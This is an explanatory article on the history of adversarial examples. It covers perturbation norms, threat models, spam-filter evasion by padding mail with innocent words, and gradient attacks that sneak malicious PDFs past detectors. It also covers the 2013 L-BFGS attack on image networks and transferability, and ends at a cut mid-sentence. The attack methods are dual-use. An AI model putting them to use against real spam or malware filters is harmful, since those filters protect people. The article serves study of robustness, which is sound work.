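# Adversarial examples: how the idea arose in deep learning, the first attack methods, and how patch attacks became a subclass

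## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still judge it correctly. The input can be an email, a sound recording or a program file, but most research uses images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term for altered images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The difference between the altered input and the original is called the perturbation. Researchers still disagree about how large a perturbation may be and how to measure it.

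### Classifiers, loss and the input gradient

The models under attack are mostly classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list. A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, with one brightness value per pixel for greyscale and three for colour. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The final step, the softmax, turns the output into one score per label. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so researchers treat them as probabilities. The highest score decides the label, and papers report it as the model's "confidence", though predictions made with 99% confidence are not necessarily right 99% of the time.

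The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is for a given input and label. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct label's score. This loss is about 0.01 if the score is 0.99 and about 4.6 if the score is 0.01. Training runs the model on many labelled images and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss. The direction of each adjustment comes from a gradient, a list of slopes showing how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. After training, the weights stay fixed and people use the model on new inputs.

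The same calculus works on the image. With the weights fixed, one can compute how the loss changes as each pixel value changes. The list of these slopes is the input gradient. If the slope at some pixel is 2, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.02. An attacker can use the slopes to change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, or do the same for the score of a chosen wrong label. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the example of a picture of an airplane, which is changed slightly in the direction that raises the probability of "cat".

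Three image collections recur in the early papers. MNIST contains handwritten digits in ten classes, with 60,000 images for training. Each is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of 3,072 numbers each, also in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and airplanes. The 2012 edition of ImageNet has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and a network that takes colour crops of 227 by 227 pixels receives more than 150,000 numbers per image. ImageNet is much harder to classify than MNIST. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used two standard networks of the time, one with an error rate of 0.94% on MNIST and the other with an error rate of 42.6% on ImageNet.

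### Measuring a perturbation

If attackers could change an image without limit, they could redraw a 3 as an 8, and the answer "8" would then be correct. Researchers therefore usually limit the size of the perturbation, which requires a way to measure it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three widely used norms. L0 is the number of pixels changed. L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each pixel. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The limit is called epsilon (ε), so an attack with an L∞ epsilon of 0.1 may change every pixel, but none by more than 0.1.

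Two changes to an MNIST-sized image show how far the norms can disagree.

| Change to a 784-pixel greyscale image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moves by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Eight pixels go from black to white | 8 | about 2.83 | 1 |

The two changes are almost the same size by L2, but they look very different. One is a faint change across the whole picture, and the other is eight white specks. By L0, the first change is 98 times larger than the second, but by L∞ it is ten times smaller.

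The reported size of a change also depends on how it is scaled. Szegedy and colleagues divide the L2 distance by the square root of the number of values, so the first change in the table would score 0.1 on their measure instead of 2.8. A full change from black to white counts as 255 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, but as 1 on a scale of 0 to 1. An epsilon therefore needs to be reported with its norm and scale. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that digital images often keep only 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range.

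Carlini and Wagner rely on earlier work suggesting that norms like these reasonably approximate how different two images look to a person, but they add that none is a perfect measure. Shifting a finely detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can be a large change under all three norms, even though a viewer would probably miss it.

### Evasion, not poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to provide a common vocabulary, divides attacks on machine learning by when they happen. A poisoning attack interferes with training, for instance by adding altered images or false labels to the data. An evasion attack changes only the input to a finished model. Adversarial examples belong to evasion, and the glossary defines one as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification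 or misbehavior" once the model is in use. Privacy attacks also target finished models, but they aim to extract information about the training data or the model itself.

A backdoor attack, a form of poisoning, can produce images that look as if they contain an adversarial patch, which is a visible pattern that replaces one region of an image. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data, such as a small white square on images that carry a chosen label, and later adds the same square to an input to trigger that label. The square works only because the attacker altered the training data, whereas a patch can fool a model trained on clean data.

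### What the attacker wants and knows

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The main division in goals is between untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do, and targeted attacks, which aim at one chosen label. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives the conditions for success in their current standard form. Let f(x) be the label the model assigns to input x, y the correct label and δ the perturbation. The attacker must keep the size of δ, in a stated norm, at or below ε. An untargeted attack then succeeds if f(x + δ) ≠ y, and a targeted one only if f(x + δ) equals the chosen label. A common untargeted method searches the permitted perturbations for the one with the highest loss.

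Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, and how much harder depends on the target. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, so an untargeted attack can succeed by getting one breed of spaniel labelled as another, while a targeted attack may have to get the spaniel labelled as a remote control. Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest, which makes their figures easier to interpret than a single success rate.

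A white-box attacker can see the model's weights and so compute the input gradient exactly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be full scores or just the winning label. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) ranks five levels of access, from an attacker with both the training data and the complete network down to one who has a collection of past inputs and outputs and cannot submit new inputs. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for the middle of this range, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

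White-box access is a strong assumption, made mainly to test a system against the worst case. It is more realistic than it seems, because an attacker without access can train a substitute model, use its gradients to make adversarial images, and try them on the real target. This often works because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, a property called transferability.

### Errors, noise and fooling images

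Models often make mistakes without an attacker. The ImageNet network with the 42.6% error rate was tested on unaltered photographs, and the NIST taxonomy does not cover such errors. Counting them as successful attacks would inflate an attack's success rate. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right 80% of the time, an attacker who can choose the easiest target class doesn't need to change the other 20% of images. A fair success rate counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

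Random noise is far less effective than an adversarial perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise to MNIST digits with a standard deviation of 1, as wide as the whole range from black to white. People could hardly read the results, yet the network still labeled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 on the same measure brought accuracy to zero. The input gradient, which gives the direction of change at each pixel that raises the loss, explains most of the gap. Random noise pushes some pixels in that direction and others in the opposite one, so the effects largely cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues expressed this formally by noting that the expected dot product between zero-mean noise and any fixed direction is zero. An adversarial perturbation pushes every pixel it changes in the direction that raises the loss.

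Fooling images are the hardest of these to distinguish from adversarial examples. Nguyen and colleagues produced them mainly with an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates images at random, keeps those that score highest for some label and repeats. On MNIST, fewer than 50 generations produced images that looked nothing like digits but that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. Networks trained on ImageNet were harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, images that started as pixel noise reached 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes, and the median confidence across all classes was about 22%. A version of the algorithm that favours symmetry and repetition raised the median to 88% in 5,000 generations. Retraining with fooling images as an extra class did not make the MNIST networks harder to fool, even after 15 rounds, but on ImageNet one round cut the median to 11.7%.

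Goodfellow and colleagues use an older name, "rubbish class" examples, for inputs that a person would place in none of the categories, and they doubt that evolutionary algorithms are needed to find them. They fed 10,000 images of Gaussian noise to an MNIST network. In 98.35% of cases it gave some digit a probability above one half, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A CIFAR-10 network did the same for 93.4% of 1,000 noise images. Nearly half of the false positives on MNIST were labeled 5 and none were labeled 8, so getting a particular label from noise takes more work. A single step along the gradient of the desired label produced that label 75.3% of the time, averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

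All these images are different because they have no original. There is therefore no perturbation to measure, and no correct label that a person would give and the model misses. Papernot and colleagues likewise describe a fooling image as one without a source class. Carlini and Wagner apply a similar test to sound. They say that hidden voice commands, which a speech recogniser accepts but a person cannot make out, are strictly speaking not adversarial examples because they do not resemble the original input.

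### Rival definitions

Not everyone would accept that exclusion. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) observes that the literature has no consistent definition, and the papers already named confirm this.

Szegedy and colleagues required the perturbation to be imperceptible. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues wrote of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", though their MNIST experiments let every pixel change by 0.25, which is visible but leaves the digits easy to read. Papernot and colleagues defined an adversarial sample by its purpose, to cause misclassification, and described the attacker's goal as an input that people still classify correctly. OpenAI's definition was broader, requiring only that an attacker had "intentionally designed" the input to cause a mistake. It sets no size limit and doesn't require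 an original image, so a fooling image qualifies if an attacker makes it.

Gilmer and colleagues adopt the OpenAI definition because they think what matters for security is that an adversary supplied the input. They then grade attackers by how tightly circumstances constrain them. The most constrained attacker can make only changes that nobody could detect by comparison with the original. The next can make noticeable changes that preserve the content, as when a pirate streaming a boxing match crops the picture to get past a copyright filter and the viewers don't mind. The third can use any input that arouses no suspicion, the fourth any input with the required payload (malware must still do its damage), and the last any input at all. They complain that papers on defences mostly assume the first case, or something close to it, without naming a real attacker who would be bound by it. The real-world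 cases in the NIST taxonomy support them. For example, it classes as evasion the case of a man who, according to US prosecutors, wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face-recognition check.

The small-perturbation definition is still used, probably because it is easy to compute with. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) calls it the most intuitive and widely accepted definition, but notes an awkward case in which the model mislabels the original and labels a near neighbour correctly. Other researchers have dropped the norm limit but kept the human check. For the "unrestricted" adversarial examples in *SCOOTER* (2025), a person must give the altered image the same label as the original and must not notice, seeing it alone, that it has been modified.

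Definitions also differ in what counts as a mistake. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares three versions, which require the model's answer on the altered input, f(x′), to differ from one of the following: (1) its answer on the original input, f(x); (2) the true label of the altered input, c(x′), such as a person's judgement; or (3) the true label of the original, c(x). All three agree if the model was right to begin with and the change leaves the true label alone. They can disagree when the change is large enough to alter the true label. Suppose a model correctly labels a 3, an attacker redraws it into an 8, and the model then answers "8". The model is right both times, but the altered image still counts as an adversarial example under the first and third versions, though not under the second.

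An image redrawn to show a different object should not count as an adversarial example. A small norm limit on the change excludes such images by making the redrawing impossible. Requiring that a person would still give the original label also excludes them, without limiting the size of the change. The second test is better for patches, because a patch can set the pixels in its region to any value and is usually in plain sight.

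## Attacks on spam filters and malware detectors before deep learning

Researchers had studied evasion attacks for almost a decade when Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that tiny changes to an image could fool a deep network. The earlier work began with spam filters, which spammers were actively trying to evade. By September 2013 it had led to a general attack that follows the gradient of a classifier's score.

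### Adding innocent words to spam

The standard spam filter of the early 2000s was a naive Bayes classifier. In training, it counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, which filter developers call "ham". It scores each word by the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in ham. A word four times as common in spam scores about +1.4, and a word four times as common in ham about −1.4. The filter adds up the scores and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent, so a word typical of ham lowers the total regardless of the words around it. A spammer can therefore leave the sales pitch unchanged and add such words until the message passes.

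The spammer first has to find out which words are innocent. Paul Graham, an early advocate of Bayesian filtering, argued in 2002 that spammers had no way to do this, because the most innocent words, such as the names of a recipient's friends and words from their work, differ from person to person. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the Bayesian filter POPFile, attacked his own program and presented the results at a 2004 MIT spam conference. Graham-Cumming (2006) recalls in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that adding random words hardly helped, with only 0.04% of the padded messages getting through.

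Graham-Cumming's second attack used feedback from delivered messages. Each message contained random words and a web bug, a remote image whose download shows the sender that the mail arrived. When a message got through, he used its random words to train a second Bayesian filter. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message delivered. Blocking remote images stops this attack. In *POPFile vs. POPFile*, Atwood welcomed Microsoft's decision to block them by default in Outlook Express.

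Sending 10,000 emails to reach one inbox makes no commercial sense, but the same effort could be worthwhile against a large group of people behind one shared filter, as Wittel and Wu point out in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*. There was also an easier way to guess the words. In a mailing-list post, *spam classification breaker* (February 2004), Graham-Cumming reported that he had collected the uncommon words near his email address online and that around 40% of them were "pure ham" to his filter. This worked less well than the feedback attack, but it weakens Graham's argument, since a spammer who harvests addresses from web pages already has those words.

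Some filters were easier to fool. Wittel and Wu took one very short spam and made 1,000 padded copies at each of several lengths. With 100 common English words added, the filter SpamBayes classified 943 of the 1,000 copies as legitimate mail. With 100 random dictionary words added, it classified none as legitimate, though it was unsure about most of them. Another filter, CRM114, caught every copy of both kinds. Graham-Cumming mentions the criticism that the test messages carried very little header information, which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily.

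### The cheapest change that works

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled the contest between spammer and filter as a mathematical game. Each change to a message has a cost to the spammer, and each delivered spam earns a fixed reward. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings a message's score down to the filter's threshold or below, which Dalvi and colleagues called the "minimum cost camouflage". The spammer makes these changes only if they cost less than the reward.

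Finding the spammer's best set of changes is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Rounding each word's contribution to the filter's score to whole steps makes the search manageable. If the spammer can only add words and wants to add as few as possible, they can start with the word that most strongly indicates legitimate mail, then add the next strongest, until the message passes.

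They tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the lowest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, a naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words, and 408 when the spammer could replace up to 20 words with synonyms.

Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that accounts for the attack. For each incoming message, it estimates the probability that a spammer produced it by disguising another message. It missed only 93 of the spam messages with added words and blocked no legitimate mail. This result depends on the generous assumptions that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer uses the best strategy against the old filter, unaware that a new one has replaced it.

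They also let the two sides take turns for several rounds. When the spammer overused innocent words, the filter began to treat them as suspicious, so the spammer dropped them. The filter then treated them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to them. The filter's performance kept alternating between two values.

### Probing an unknown filter

Spammers rarely know a filter's weights, so Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) studied an attacker who can only send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocks. This was later called a black-box attack. The attacker starts with one spam message that the filter blocks and one legitimate message that it accepts, then looks for a message that the filter accepts and that differs as little as possible from the spam.

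Lowd and Meek considered linear classifiers, such as naive Bayes, which multiply each feature of the input by a fixed weight, add the results and compare the sum with a threshold. The attacker first turns a spam message into a legitimate message one feature at a time. When the classifier's verdict changes, the last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. If the features are continuous, the attacker can then vary each of the others until the verdict changes, which gives its weight relative to that feature's. The best attack changes only the feature with the most weight relative to how much the attacker minds changing it.

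Word features are harder for the attacker because a word is either present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's verdict is NP-complete. Their attack avoids learning the filter's weights. It treats the legitimate message as the spam plus a long list of changes. The attacker shortens the list by undoing any single change, or replacing any two changes with one other change, whenever the resulting message still gets through.

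When neither step works, the list is at most twice as long as the shortest possible one. If a list less than half as long existed, its most helpful change would help more than the two least helpful changes in the current list combined, so the attacker could still make a swap. The number of test messages grows only polynomially with the number of features.

For a realistic test, the filters were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. With a list of the 1,000 most common English words, successful attacks on a naive Bayes filter changed a median of 34 words and took a median of about 25,000 test messages. A dictionary of 23,000 words reduced the median number of changes to 23 but raised the number of test messages to 261,000. Successful attacks on a maximum entropy filter, another linear type, needed fewer of both, with medians of 12 words and 10,000 messages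 on the shorter list. These medians exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a first word that flipped the verdict, which made up 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of runs against maximum entropy.

The figures are also for a filter that stays the same while the attacker probes it. According to Graham-Cumming, the same two researchers found in a companion paper that retraining the filter stopped all the attacks they tried, even when the new training data contained attack messages.

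### Classifying the attacks

By 2006 there were enough different attacks to need a classification. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed classifying them along three axes, using a network intrusion detector as its main example.

| Axis | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative: the attacker influences the training data | Exploratory: the attacker leaves training alone and probes or analyses the system |
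| Specificity | Targeted: the attack concerns one input or a small set | Indiscriminate: any input from a broad class will do |
| Security violation | Integrity: harmful inputs pass as normal | Availability: errors of both kinds make the system unusable |

Causative attacks are now usually called poisoning. Evasion, including the spammer's added words, is exploratory and violates integrity. Graham-Cumming used "Bayesian poisoning" for both kinds, so his article's title is misleading by later standards. In one attack he describes, which is poisoning in the modern sense, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to a filter's training spam, so the filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

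Barreno and colleagues call an attack "targeted" if the attacker wants a particular input misjudged, such as one intrusion. Later work on images uses the word for attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. The choice of wrong label hardly arises with a spam filter, which can give only one wrong answer for each message. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, keeps the older sense and calls attacks that aim for a chosen label "error-specific".

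### Following the gradient

The attacks on spam filters relied on linearity. In a linear classifier, a feature has the same weight whatever else the input contains, so an attacker who knows the weights knows what to change. Many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov seemed to confirm this in 2013, when they attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files. The detector was a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Its RBF kernel scores an input by its closeness to stored training examples, which allows a curved boundary. Their most aggressive attack worked on 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suggested that the nonlinearity made the detector robust.

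Biggio and Roli explain that inference's flaw: the attack suited linear classifiers, so its failure showed little about what a better attack could do. The gradient of a nonlinear classifier's score at a given point shows which features matter there. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, used this gradient to build an attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which appeared in September 2013 and went online as a preprint in 2017.

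The attack applies to any classifier that computes a score g(x) whose slope is defined almost everywhere. Positive scores mean "malicious" and negative ones "legitimate". The attacker starts with a malicious sample x₀ and looks for the x with the lowest score, subject to

d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

where d measures the distance between two samples and d_max is the most the attacker may change, the same role that epsilon plays for images. The attacker does not stop as soon as the score falls below zero, because the defender could then catch the sample by moving the threshold slightly. A very low score leaves a margin of safety.

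The attacker searches by gradient descent. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient and moves x a short distance in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If x is then farther than d_max from x₀, the attacker projects it back onto the edge of the permitted region. The search ends when further steps barely lower the score.

Descent on g(x) alone can go wrong in two ways. It can get stuck on a flat stretch where the score is still positive. It can also drift into a region with no training data, where nothing has forced the score to be meaningful. The second danger is greater for an attacker who has only an estimate of g. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards resemblance to legitimate samples, and minimised

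F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n known legitimate samples xᵢ. The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ and shrinks with distance at a rate set by h, so the sum estimates how densely legitimate samples surround x. The weight λ controls how strongly this density influences the search, and λ = 0 removes its effect. This influence makes the path less direct, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score but is less likely to get stuck.

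They considered two levels of attacker knowledge: perfect knowledge, or white-box access, and limited knowledge, a gray-box setting. With limited knowledge, the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but not the weights or the training data. The attacker collects other samples of the same kind, submits them to the target to get labels, trains a surrogate, or substitute, model on the labeled samples, and relies on transferability to fool the target.

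### Digits and PDF files

In a small demonstration on MNIST digits, Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s, then altered a 3 until the SVM classified it as a 7. They limited the sum of all the pixel changes to 5,000 grey levels on the 0-to-255 scale, equivalent to turning about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. Without the density term, the classifier's score fell quickly and the final image looked only faintly like a 7. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. The density term thus worked against the modern requirement that a person should still see a 3, which Biggio and colleagues did not impose because they wanted only to show how the attack changes its input.

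The main experiment used 500 malicious PDF files from a public collection and 500 benign ones from the web. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's internal structure. The attacker could only add keywords, because appending new objects to a PDF is easy but removing one can corrupt the file. The distance d was the number of keywords added, up to 50. Biggio and colleagues set each detector to flag 0.5% of benign files by mistake, and measured how many malicious files it missed as d_max increased. Fixing the false alarm rate makes the comparison fair, because a detector could otherwise catch more attacks just by flagging more files.

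Linear SVMs failed almost completely after 5 to 10 keyword additions. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually /Linearized, until it reached a cap of 100 occurrences, and then moved on to the next. SVMs with an RBF kernel also failed, but only after more additions. Attackers with limited knowledge, who trained surrogates on only 100 samples, a fifth the size of the original training set, achieved evasion rates only slightly below those with perfect knowledge.

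The neural networks, which had a single hidden layer of 5 or 20 units, at first seemed much more robust. Their gradient contains the factor g(1 − g), where g is the network's output between 0 and 1. If the network gives a malicious file an output of 0.999, this factor is about 0.001 and the gradient nearly vanishes. For many files, the descent therefore stopped after a few steps or never started. Adding the density term at λ = 500 gave the attacker a direction to follow even where the score was flat, and evasion became much more successful. Most of the networks' apparent robustness had therefore come from a weakness in the first attack. The same term made attacks on linear SVMs less efficient, since their gradient already pointed the right way.

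Keyword counts are a convenient target because an attacker can easily turn the altered counts back into a working file, for example by inserting comments to raise the count of /Comment. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that other representations, such as counts of short byte or character sequences, are much harder to turn back into a working file.

### The question of priority

Biggio and Roli trace the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers to the spam papers of 2004 and 2005. Many later papers date the study of adversarial examples from 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues' paper appeared at a conference, and Biggio and Roli call this dating the field's "primary misconception". They also point to a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments and an annual workshop on AI and security that had reached its tenth edition by 2017. They argue that deep-learning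 researchers independently rediscovered several older ideas, including attacks through surrogate models, iterative attacks with projected gradients, and retraining a classifier on simulated attacks, which Dalvi and colleagues had tried in 2004.

Biggio and Roli are not neutral, since both co-wrote the 2013 paper, but most of their case is easy to check against the older papers. The spam research concerned evasion, and a spam message padded with 20 innocent words is an adversarial example by the broad test that a person would still judge the input correctly. The 2013 paper also includes the surrogate attack, though only in a form where the attacker knows the type of classifier. Biggio and Roli say that the paper contained the first adversarial examples on MNIST digits against nonlinear algorithms, but its digit test used a linear SVM, and the nonlinear classifiers it defeated were PDF detectors.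 The paper credits its use of gradients to an earlier technique by Polina Golland for finding the directions that separate two classes.

Biggio and Roli claim only a "parallel discovery" of the gradient attacks, from different starting points. Biggio and colleagues began with an attacker who wants to get a harmful file past a detector. They allowed only changes such an attacker could really make, so their PDF attack only adds keywords, and they looked for the lowest score within a fixed limit on the amount of change. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change that would alter the label. Biggio and Roli think the first approach tests security better, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works. They regard the belief that adversarial examples must be minimal as another misconception.

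The image result, however, was surprising because the change needed was so small. Nobody expected a padded spam message to look unaltered, and the victim of a malicious PDF never sees its keyword counts, but a person can directly compare two versions of a photograph. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues expected that changing the label would take a visible change to the background or the object, but found that almost imperceptible changes were enough.

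## The 2013 finding that deep networks fail on tiny changes to an image

*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which Szegedy and colleagues posted online on 21 December 2013, showed that changes too small to see can make networks that recognise photographs fail. They presented it the next year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). A few months before it was posted, Biggio and colleagues had used a similar search to get malicious PDF files past small neural networks. Goodfellow (2016), a co-author of the Szegedy paper, lists Biggio's attack before it in a lecture's timeline of the field. A decade later, ICLR (2024) made the Szegedy paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award.

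### The assumption about nearby images

It seems safe to expect a network that correctly labels a photograph of a bus to give the same label to a copy with invisible changes. Szegedy and colleagues state this expectation in terms of a radius. Around an image x, there should be some small ε such that the network gives the correct label a high probability on every image x + r with ‖r‖ < ε, where r is the perturbation and ‖r‖ is its size. If the network's output varies continuously, such an ε exists for any correctly labelled image, because ε can be arbitrarily small. The expectation that mattered was that ε would be large enough to cover changes nobody can see.

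Many kernel methods, such as the SVMs with an RBF kernel that Biggio and colleagues attacked, rely on this kind of smoothness. Researchers hoped that the many layers of a deep network would also let it recognise the same object in photographs taken from different angles, which can differ greatly when compared pixel by pixel. They took for granted that it would handle the easier case of images almost identical to a training image. Szegedy and colleagues' main result was that deep networks fail in this easier case.

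High test scores had not revealed this weakness, because test images normally come from the same source as the training images. In a set of slides, Goodfellow (2018) explains that an attacker can break the assumptions behind such scores by deliberately moving inputs away from the training distribution and by repeatedly sending an input that causes a mistake. According to Goodfellow, Szegedy's result first made deep-learning researchers pay attention to mistakes of this kind.

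The statistician Cosma Shalizi was less surprised. He points out in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) that even ten million training images leave big gaps around every image. Training rewards a network only for its answers on those images, not for varying its output smoothly in the gaps, so in his view the network does what its designers built it to do.

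### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues posed the attack as an optimisation problem. Given an image x with m pixel values, a classifier f and a wrong label l, find the perturbation r that will

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The first condition makes the attack targeted. The second keeps every pixel value between black and white, so the result is still a valid image. The solution is the closest image to x that the network labels l.

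Solving this exactly is hard. The label f(x + r) stays the same over a whole region and then switches abruptly, so it has no slope to guide the search. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on the label with the loss for label l, which falls smoothly as the network comes to favour l:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The positive constant c sets how heavily changes to the image are penalized. This method would find the exact answer to the original problem if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate dips. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the search can stop in a dip that is not the deepest. The distances in the paper are therefore upper limits, and smaller perturbations may exist.

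They ran the search with box-constrained L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno), a general-purpose optimiser. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. Newton's method also uses the curvature, or how quickly the slopes change, so it can take longer and better-aimed steps. But storing the curvature takes a table with a row and a column for every pixel value, which means about 615,000 entries for an MNIST digit and more than 20 billion for an ImageNet photograph. L-BFGS avoids building that table by estimating the curvature from a short record of its recent steps and how the slopes changed along each one. "Box-constrained" means that the optimiser also keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1.

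### The role of the constant c

A larger c favours a smaller change because c multiplies the size of the perturbation. The invented figures below show this for four candidate perturbations. The loss is cross-entropy, and the network switches to the target label only for the last two candidates. For each value of c, the optimiser picks the candidate with the lowest total.

| Size of change | Loss for target label | Target's probability | Total at c = 0.1 | Total at c = 1 | Total at c = 2 |
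|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.7% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 13.5% | 2.1 | 3.0 | **4.0** |
| 2 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.7 | **2.5** | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 90% | **0.4** | 3.1 | 6.1 |

At c = 0.1 the penalty on changing the image is small, and the optimiser returns the largest perturbation, which succeeds but is larger than necessary. At c = 1 it returns the smallest perturbation that works. At c = 2 the penalty is so large that the optimiser returns a perturbation too small for the attack to succeed. An attacker who wants the smallest successful change should therefore look for the largest c at which the attack still works.

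Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they searched for the minimum c > 0 whose solution gets the label l. That wording is backwards, because c multiplies the term for the size of the change, and a c close to zero puts almost no limit on that size. It would be correct if the constant multiplied the loss instead, as it does in Tabacof and Valle's *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015). There, a constant of zero always fails, because the optimiser then minimises only the size of the change and leaves the image as it is. The search raises the constant from a very low value until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halves the interval between the last failure and the first success.

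Carlini and Wagner restate the 2013 attack with c multiplying the size term and describe the search as looking for the value of c that gives the smallest distance, which avoids the problem. They also square the distance, as does *Foolbox* (2017), a software library of attacks. Squaring does not change which image is closest, but it changes the value of c that leads to it.

### Results on photographs and digits

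Szegedy and colleagues report that for every network and every sample they tried, they found an adversarial example that looked the same as the original. The largest network had about a billion adjustable weights and had learned from about ten million unlabelled YouTube images. They added a classifier that used this network's features to detect cars, then altered pictures of cars until the classifier no longer recognised them.

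The best-known pictures in the paper come from tests on AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Szegedy and colleagues chose photographs at random and altered each one until AlexNet labelled it "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on the paper's scaled L2 measure, which is a typical change of about 1.7 levels on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. They had to magnify the perturbations ten times to make them visible in print.

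They took most of their measurements on MNIST, with six small models. Three were linear classifiers that differed only in weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights during training. Two were networks with two hidden layers. The last was a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns features by reconstructing its input, with a classifier on top. The distortion in the table is the average needed to reduce a model's accuracy on its training images to zero.

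| Model | Test error on unaltered digits | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, stronger weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, extreme weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder of 400 units with classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Accuracy on ordinary digits did not protect against small changes. The two networks with hidden layers made the fewest errors on the test set, yet distortions of about 0.06 were enough to make them misclassify digits. Extreme weight decay more than doubled the necessary distortion, but the model then misclassified a fifth of ordinary digits. The linear models failed too, which counts against explanations that blame the depth of deep networks.

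Gaussian noise more than 16 times the size of the adversarial perturbations still left 51% of the digits correctly classified. Noise of 0.1 caused no errors on the training images for either network with two hidden layers. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits.

### The same examples fool other networks

Szegedy and colleagues discovered that adversarial examples made for one deep network can also fool another, a property called transferability. They gave the examples made for each of the six MNIST models to the other five, and the examples fooled some models more often than others. The test checked whether adversarial examples depend on one network's particular weights. Training starts from random weights, so two networks can reach similar accuracy with quite different ones, and an image tuned against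 the first could have been harmless to the second.

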